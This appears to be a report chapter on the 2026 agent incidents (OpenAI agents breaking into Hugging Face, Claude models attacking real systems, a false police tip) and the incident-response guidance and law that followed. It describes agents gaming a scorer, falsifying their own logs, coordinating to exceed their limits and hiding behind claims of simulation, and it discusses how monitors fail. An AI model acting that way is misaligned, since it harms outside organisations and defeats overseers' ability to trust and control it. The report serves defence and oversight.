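Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system whose owner it did not identify. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI had an alert about suspicious activity in its own research systems, which agents had also broken into. Only on 20 July did it find evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

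### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited outside investigators: Wijk and Cotra from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They estimate that this covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

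OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they lost nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They could not run the research model themselves.

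The investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents described a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. Their counts of messages and participants are therefore more dependable than their account of what the agents in the attack were trying to do.

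A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after a crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants deeper inquiries into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take months. Anthropic later agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to examine Anthropic's own incidents, including transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

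### What the agents were after

Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the scorer, the program that marks the test, and hundreds of agents were in this position.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how this check worked. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

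OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. The investigators' explanation, that the agents were trying to learn how the marking worked, fits the evidence better because the agents already had a way to produce answers. The difference affects what a laboratory should protect, since keeping answer keys offline would do little to stop agents from looking for information about the marking.

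At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, but the investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These may be different records. The five countries' agencies had already advised that agents should not be able to alter their own logs, and these findings are the best evidence so far for that advice.

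The agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack anyway. One agent refused, describing another agent's activity as malicious.

### Claude's attacks on real companies

Anthropic searched its own records and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner, and in each the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

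Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes what the models did:

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
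| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Tested whether the internet was real, at first concluded it was a replica, and stopped when it realised the mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning referred to its targets as simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from its written reasoning. Anthropic now attributes the cases to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

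The evidence for this comes from reruns. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped only by chance, since it continued in most of its reruns.

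### A false tip to the police

The summer's incidents took place in hacking tests, and in September Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases from other tests and the company's own work. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some cases involved websites belonging to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and informed the White House and each agency.

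The best-known case, on 18 July, involved no hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing.

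Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October about the false tip Claude had submitted to their unsolved murder website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. More than eleven weeks had passed since the tip. The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

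In a separate case, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but sent them anyway. Anyone who tests an agent on a live website should have ordinary software block the final submission rather than rely on the agent to stop. The furniture maker, for example, could test its invoice agent on a supplier's website by letting it fill in an order form but disabling the step that sends it.

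### Where earlier advice fell short

Much of the earlier guidance recommends sandboxes without explaining how to confirm that they work. OpenAI's agents got out through a service they needed to install software. Anthropic's test partner had left the internet connected by mistake, and in the Philadelphia case the live web was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out to unauthorised outside systems in recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools. This result is reassuring about those tools, but the company's worst incidents took place in a partner's environment. An organisation should test its isolation before each run, for example by trying to reach an outside website from within the sandbox, and should check every service that the agents share.

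In a 2023 white paper, OpenAI had already questioned whether existing sandboxes would contain very capable agents, and had suggested strict controls on network traffic.

The second weak point was the guidance's focus on outside attackers. Prompt injection was OWASP's top risk for language models, and Meta's Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. OWASP's list does include "rogue agents", and the five countries' agencies did warn of an agent that turns off security updates. But in the agencies' example, one agent misuses access it already has, and none of their scenarios resembles hundreds of agents breaking into another company to find out how a test is marked.

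The message board also made it harder to distinguish an agent's own misbehaviour from an outside attack. Agents that joined it received assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. One agent, which coordinated several large projects, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Such assignments affect the agent that reads them in much the same way as a prompt injection, even though another copy of the same model wrote them. If the furniture maker uses several agents, each should treat requests from the others as untrusted text unless the software can confirm that the sender has authority to make them.

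Earlier advice also tended to assume that agents work together only when someone connects them. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. The agents divided up the work and made rules for holding or vetoing actions. Some agreed to ruin their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. The coordination often broke down, and by 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues still believe the group reached results that even a long-running single agent probably could not have.

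The investigators note that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. The four Claude incidents, by contrast, involved agents working alone. A monitor that examines one agent at a time could have caught those incidents, but when hundreds of agents are planning something together, it might detect only a harmless-looking note. Organisations that run many agents also need to watch the services the agents share.

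### What the laboratories changed

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls | Hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners, and suspended live web access in internal evaluations |
| Monitoring | Is extending AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing | Added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person |
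| Training and testing | Penalises unsafe behaviour in more training runs and sets thresholds for stepping in | Tests models on a faulty task that has no permitted solution, and repairs training tasks that reward misbehaviour |
| Incident response | Is defining who must respond to misaligned behaviour and who can stop a run | Publishes regular reports on model behaviour |

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. A more important change is that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

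When Anthropic replayed its incidents, one new monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor should probably judge at least some actions without reading the agent's reasons for them.

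Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic suspended live web access, which is the most drastic change to its testing. The suspension removes the risk to outsiders in the affected tests but makes them less realistic, because a copied website won't contain every odd form or broken link an agent will meet in use.

On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it, and locked away the research model's files. It plans to extend its alignment tests, which look for problems such as deception and ignoring set limits, to models it uses only internally. Holding back a model that fails these tests can be a stronger safeguard than adding another layer of isolation because it also protects customers with poor sandboxes, although OpenAI sets the standard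 and judges the results itself.

### Security failures or pursuit of the score

One explanation for the summer's incidents is that they were ordinary security failures. Every attack depended on a fault that a security team could in principle have fixed, such as a vulnerable shared service, an internet connection left open or an alert that nobody acted on. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes this view of Anthropic's cases, writing that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions but warns that they "do not make a rogue AI". It separates what the models did from what the systems around them permitted.

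The other explanation is that training taught the models to pursue a good score past the limits people had set. OpenAI's review of its training records supports this. In one exercise, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the website had no control for this. The agent took over the machine it was working on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal piece published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

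Anthropic's evidence for this second explanation is weaker. The company found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause.

Two sets of experiments indicate that an agent's behaviour depends on the model and at least as much on the system around it. Anthropic put different models in the same simulated situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI instead varied the software around the model. In preliminary tests, its product scaffold and standing instructions cut the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

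A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough for a company that runs so many agents. It would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to about seven, and a single agent started the main message board. But seven agents would have had far less help from one another.

If the security explanation is right, organisations should use familiar remedies: fix known flaws, separate systems, give each agent its own short-lived credentials and monitor outgoing traffic. The furniture maker's IT manager could do most of this without knowing how the model was trained.

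If the models exceed their limits to get higher scores, these measures are still necessary but will become less reliable, because better models will find faults that people have missed. Developers then have to remove impossible tasks, stop rewarding shortcuts and hold back models that fail alignment tests. Deployers can't retrain a model, but they can avoid recreating the conditions that led to the attack. The early Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Suppose the clerk tells the invoice agent to clear every invoice by Friday, and one has no matching purchase order. To finish the task, the agent might create an order itself. The company should tell it that "no match found" is an acceptable result, and let it stop there.

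The second explanation also makes it harder to know whether a fix has worked. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. They might avoid such actions on the real internet, or they might claim that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. A test on the live web could show which they would do, but it would expose outsiders to the behaviour that led Anthropic to cut the connection.

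## October to December 2026: monitoring, stopping and reporting

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their limits. This followed a summer in which agents had escaped their test environments and attacked real organisations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the developers involved included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

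The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) says they especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, such as those OpenAI was testing in July. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers. The furniture maker isn't the intended reader, but it can use much of the advice on a smaller scale.

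### Ten practices in five stages

The right-hand column applies each stage to the invoice agent.

| Stage | Practices | What the furniture maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond | Limit payments to verified accounts; decide who can stop the agent, and rehearse it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Flag payments that have no matching order; plant a false one now and then to test the flag |
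| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the prompts and logs; withdraw the agent's access to the bank |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Run the same invoices again with the payment tool disconnected |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Phone the supplier; report a serious case to the authorities; warn other customers of the same vendor |

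Several of the technical controls would have made the July attack harder. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the organisation discards after one task, so that an agent can't leave a note there for the next one. They also want organisations to restrict agents to the intended communication channels and to find every place where an agent could leave something that outlasts its run, such as OpenAI's shared package store. They want organisations to give particular attention to the risk of an agent copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or running a model where nobody monitors it. An agent that managed either might carry on after its operator had shut down the original.

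Any network access that an agent needs should go through a single monitored gateway that records the traffic. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. For example, an agent searching everywhere for a missing order number will probably find a payroll folder accidentally left open to all staff, even though employees might never notice it.

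Single-use machines can make it harder to collect evidence, because discarding the machine also discards whatever the agent left on it. The logs therefore have to go to a separate system while the agent is still running, and the agent must not be able to change them there. In a self-check for companies, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their evidence or only say they found no sign of tampering. Finding no sign became much less reassuring after OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records.

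The second practice concerns people. The agencies recommend drills, a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, says few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures, and it runs exercises to help them prepare. In one exercise, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real.

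Saul (2026), who heads the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to incidents, recommends that companies prepare before an incident by listing the accounts and keys their software uses, tracing where data flows, and recording how the system fails and where an intrusion could pass for normal behaviour. They should also draw up a decision tree showing what they can cut off without halting their business, and the consequences of doing nothing. The furniture maker's tree would fit on a page. The company can cut off the agent's bank access at any time, because the clerk can make payments herself, but shutting down the whole mailbox would also stop customers' orders.

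### What counts as a control incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have imposed that measure to define the task or ensure human oversight, though it can be implicit. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

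"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which the agent follows an attacker's instruction. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical machinery.

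The exclusion is useful because the two problems need different fixes. After an injection, the furniture maker should look for the planted text and who sent it, then block the route it came in by. An uninstructed action involves no attacker, and its cause may lie in the model's training, the task or the scaffold. Separate counts would also help show whether newer models stay within limits more reliably, since a surge in attacks could hide that in a combined count.

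The boundary is less clear in some everyday cases:

| What the invoice agent does | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a hidden instruction in an invoice and pays a fraudster | No | An adversary directed it |
| Invents a purchase order so that it can clear an invoice by Friday | Yes | Nobody told it to, and it defeats the order check |
| Splits a €1,500 bill in two to stay below the €1,000 approval limit | Yes | It avoids human approval, even though the supplier gets the right amount |
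| Tries to open the payroll, but the access system refuses | Probably a near-miss | The control held, but one wrong permission would have let the agent in |
| Misreads an amount and overpays a supplier | Unclear | It broke no stated limit, but paying only what is owed is arguably an implicit policy |
| Pays a bill because a warehouse trainee asked it to | Unclear | The trainee may be neither the operator nor an adversary |

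The overpayment shows how much "implicit" could cover. If every operator has an implicit policy against mistakes, any costly error is a control incident, and only the word "significant" excludes small ones. It would be more sensible to count only cases where the agent bypassed a limit, and to treat a misread figure as an ordinary malfunction. More oddly, if the trainee doesn't count as the operator, the payment was "uninstructed" even though the agent did exactly what he asked.

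The attack on Hugging Face raises a similar problem, because many of the agents were carrying out assignments from other agents. If the agents giving the assignments count as adversaries, part of the attack falls outside the category. The agencies are very unlikely to have intended this, and their definition covers "one or more" agents, so it makes more sense to treat the group as a single actor.

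Other official descriptions cover different incidents. The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". Under this wording, the payment to the fraudster would count, because the clerk never intended it, while an agent that disabled a monitor inside a test might not. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a different term, "loss of control", for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A split invoice falls far short of that. Anyone comparing incident counts will first have to check which definition each count used.

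The definition helps the clerk little in the first hour, when she sees a payment to an unfamiliar account and can't yet tell whether the agent obeyed hidden text or acted unprompted. In either case, she should cut off the agent's access to the bank and leave the classification to whoever investigates.

### Whether AI systems should be the main monitors

According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the companies building the most capable models had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is so much data to go through (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

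Human reviewers would struggle to read every agent's full record. The record of one long run can exceed a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The amount to review is also growing. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, says that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Human approvers also missed far more dangerous commands than the automatic classifier did in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers.

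In the sentence Johnson quotes, the agencies recommend that both people and AI systems red-team an organisation's controls before use. Johnson interprets the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI monitors, but the sentence doesn't establish who should do the daily monitoring. The fourth practice, validating and securing monitors, is more relevant because it applies whether the monitor is a person or a model.

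The case against leaving the work mainly to AI became stronger during the autumn. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what it reveals when asked to. Both changes weaken monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

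In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If METR is right, the main reason for thinking the risk low will disappear as the models become more capable, so Anthropic will have to improve its monitoring to keep it low.

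Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, also told the Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Apollo sells a monitoring product, so it benefits from this concern, but the institute, which has nothing to sell, reached a similar conclusion. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories quickly locked down their test environments after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. OpenAI's experience with its agents' message board supports her argument.

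It is still impractical for people to read everything, and the right division of work between people and automated checks depends on scale. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of ordinary actions, the rate at which Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked them. The invoice agent takes 400 actions a day, so the clerk would get one or two false alarms a day and could look into each properly. A developer running 10,000 such agents would get 16,000 a day and would need a second automated check to decide which ones people see.

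People can still test the monitor, but reading random samples isn't enough. If one in 10,000 of the actions it lets through is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At ten seconds each, that would take 83 hours. Planting known bad actions is much quicker and shows how many of them the monitor misses. But testers can only plant kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of, and few people would have thought to plant a harmless-looking note in a store of software packages.

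Cybersecurity and AI experts told CyberScoop that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best. That is probably right if each is used for what it does well. For the invoice agent, ordinary code can refuse unknown accounts, an AI monitor can look for odd patterns across hundreds of emails, and the clerk can judge the few doubtful payments. A developer needs the same three but must rely on the AI monitor for much more of the work, and so has more reason to let outsiders test that monitor.

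### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. Organisations should also have a way to block, contain or stop an agent's activity quickly. Johnson reports that the agencies want top executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after hearing about the relevant risks.

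Involving executives could dangerously delay a pause. The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend. If a pause had required briefing senior managers, much of that weekend might have passed before they agreed. OpenAI's newer 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert suits an emergency better.

It makes sense to let many people, and some software, stop an agent, but to let only a few people restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the whole incident, while a mistaken pause often does little harm. OpenAI's restart in July let its agents build a second message board.

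The trigger should depend on the consequences of a false alarm. If stopping the invoice agent for an afternoon costs the furniture maker €200 in extra work, and a fraudulent payment costs €4,180, a pause that would prevent the payment is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 5% (200 ÷ 4,180). The clerk shouldn't wait until she is sure. A false alarm would do much more harm at a hospital that relies on an agent to schedule urgent operations. The hospital may need a human scheduler to take over before it stops the agent, and that person has to be available at night.

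Software can suspend the invoice agent's payments without waiting for a person's decision if the agent tries to pay an unknown account, requests access to the payroll or stops writing to its log. For less clear signs, such as an unusual number of payments to one supplier, the software could withdraw access to the bank but let the agent keep sorting the mail. The company should set these rules before anything goes wrong, because a busy clerk will have good reasons to let the agent finish.

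The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. Restarting requires better evidence than stopping, and a different person should gather it. At the furniture maker, someone other than the clerk should run the invoices that caused the trouble through the agent again, with the payment tool disconnected. If the agent invents another purchase order, the company hasn't fixed the cause, even if it has deleted the false order. A clean result is weaker evidence, because an agent can behave differently on a second run, so the manager might restore payments gradually, starting with small bills.

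An outsider could help a large developer judge whether a restart is safe, since the staff who run the test also want its results. The agencies recommend independent external auditors without naming any. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few small non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Such firms know how to trace an intruder and preserve evidence, while METR and Redwood know more about how models behave. An incident like July's needs both kinds of expertise, and whoever investigates needs enough access to disagree with the company.

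### What to disclose, to whom and how soon

The last three practices deal with affected parties, the government and the public. They are voluntary, though some companies also have legal duties to report.

An affected company needs to learn within hours which of its systems the agent reached, even if the details are incomplete, so that it can change its passwords and check its records. A government agency needs enough detail to warn other organisations with the same weakness. The public can usually wait longer for a reliable explanation. Anthropic published its first explanation of its attacks on outside companies on 30 July and withdrew it in September.

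OpenAI's main difficulty in July was finding out what its agents had done. It linked them to the attack a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. A rule requiring companies to notify victims within, say, 24 hours of discovery wouldn't have shortened that week. Poor monitoring can therefore delay disclosure even at a company that follows every reporting rule, and a deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a weak incentive to look for incidents.

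How much to disclose should depend on how serious the incident is, but there is no common scale. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to set up their own severity scoring and leave incident severity scores for future work. They mention two factors, what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. An action can be alarming but have little effect, as when an agent breaks into a bank and changes nothing. Anthropic and the Philadelphia police judged Claude's false tip very differently. Separate scores for the action and its effects would at least show where such parties disagree.

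OpenAI has called for standards on disclosure. Developers have a legitimate reason to want them, because a company that reports its failures can look worse than a rival that says nothing. Thousands of escapes may have gone unreported, so the number of published incidents may partly reflect which companies search their records and admit what they find. But a developer that helps write the standard can also make it lenient, for example by exempting incidents that happen in tests. That exemption would cover most of the summer's known attacks.

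The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is an early attempt at a shared commitment. The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that six countries and ten companies had signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Without a common scale, a signatory has wide freedom to decide that its own incident wasn't serious. In July, OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, so the Call may still be useful if it gives the companies a known contact at each other's security teams.

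NIST had started work on the wider subject before the attack. It held a workshop on incident management on 14 May, in response to a federal directive, and published the report in November. According to NIST, the workshop covered attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunctions as well as control incidents, so the invoice agent's payment to a fraudster and its misread figures would both fit. NIST's areas for future work include updating its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, helping model developers to prepare, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents. These are sensible areas, but the ten practices still leave much unfinished. In November, a developer that wanted to follow the advice on reporting would still have had to decide for itself how bad an incident must be to be reported.

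### What outside victims get

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the agencies' practices leave victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded Mitiga, a company that sells incident response services, so he benefits if potential victims spend more on preparing. His objection is still fair, because the practices are written mainly for the organisations that run the agents, and an agent's victims may never have heard of it or its developer.

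The agencies recommend a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with those parties. But the channel helps victims only if they know whose agent it was. Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but still couldn't name the system's owner when it published its account.

Another gap is who pays for the damage AI systems cause. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should: "if you break it, you pay for it". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also describes a lawsuit that a legal advocacy group filed against OpenAI the day before the hearing. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It isn't asking for damages, so winning wouldn't pay for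 anyone's clean-up. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Potential victims can do some preparation themselves. SANS asks companies whether their incident plans cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. It also asks whether they could quickly switch to a model they control if their AI provider refused to process the evidence. A provider's safeguards may block an analyst's copy of malicious code as an attempt to misuse the model.

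The furniture maker could write a one-page plan in case a stranger's agent gets into its supplier records. The plan should list emergency contacts for its bank and software vendors, and what to request from the agent's owner: a list of every record the agent read or changed, the passwords it obtained, and confirmation that it has stopped. The company also needs its own logs and a recent copy of the supplier accounts, because the owner may take weeks to answer and the next payments are due on Friday.

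## Binding law for agents up to December 2026

Few laws mention AI agents, but several already bind the companies that build and use them. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's strictest requirements, most of which will apply from December 2027. California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under laws that long predate AI agents. The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures.

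### How the AI Act covers agents

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act still covers agents, because it defines an AI system as one that works with varying levels of autonomy and produces outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the same view.

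An agent usually falls under two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the finished system. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, comply with copyright law and summarise their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, secure it and report serious incidents. Models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations count as posing systemic risk. The Commission can add other models, and their autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

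The rules for the finished system depend on its purpose. The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets heavy requirements for uses it lists as "high-risk". For most other systems, it mainly requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated content.

### The invoice agent and a hiring agent

The high-risk list includes critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Matching and paying suppliers' invoices is not on it, so the invoice agent has few duties under the Act. If the agent writes to suppliers' staff, they generally must be told that they are dealing with AI. The agent would become high-risk if the furniture maker also used it to judge whether private customers could afford to pay in instalments, because assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list.

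Suppose the furniture maker also buys an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and drafts rejection letters. This agent is high-risk, even if it runs on the same model and scaffold as the invoice agent. Nannini and colleagues would also class an agent that only arranges interviews as high-risk if it uses applicants' characteristics to decide whom to schedule. The developer of a high-risk agent must manage its risks throughout its life, keep logs, design it for human oversight and, before selling it, show that it meets these requirements.

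These duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the current dates:

| Rule | Applies from | Invoice agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
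| Ban on practices such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Duties of the underlying model's developer | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | If it writes to suppliers' staff | If it writes to applicants |
| Requirements for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No | No |

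Nannini and colleagues found in April that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for AI models, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission has since finalised transparency guidelines, which its press release describes as covering "chatbots and AI agents" (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines contain wording aimed at agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. They help a company decide when its agent must identify itself as AI, but not how to oversee an agent used for hiring. On its page about agents, the Commission still describes its thinking as "only preliminary".

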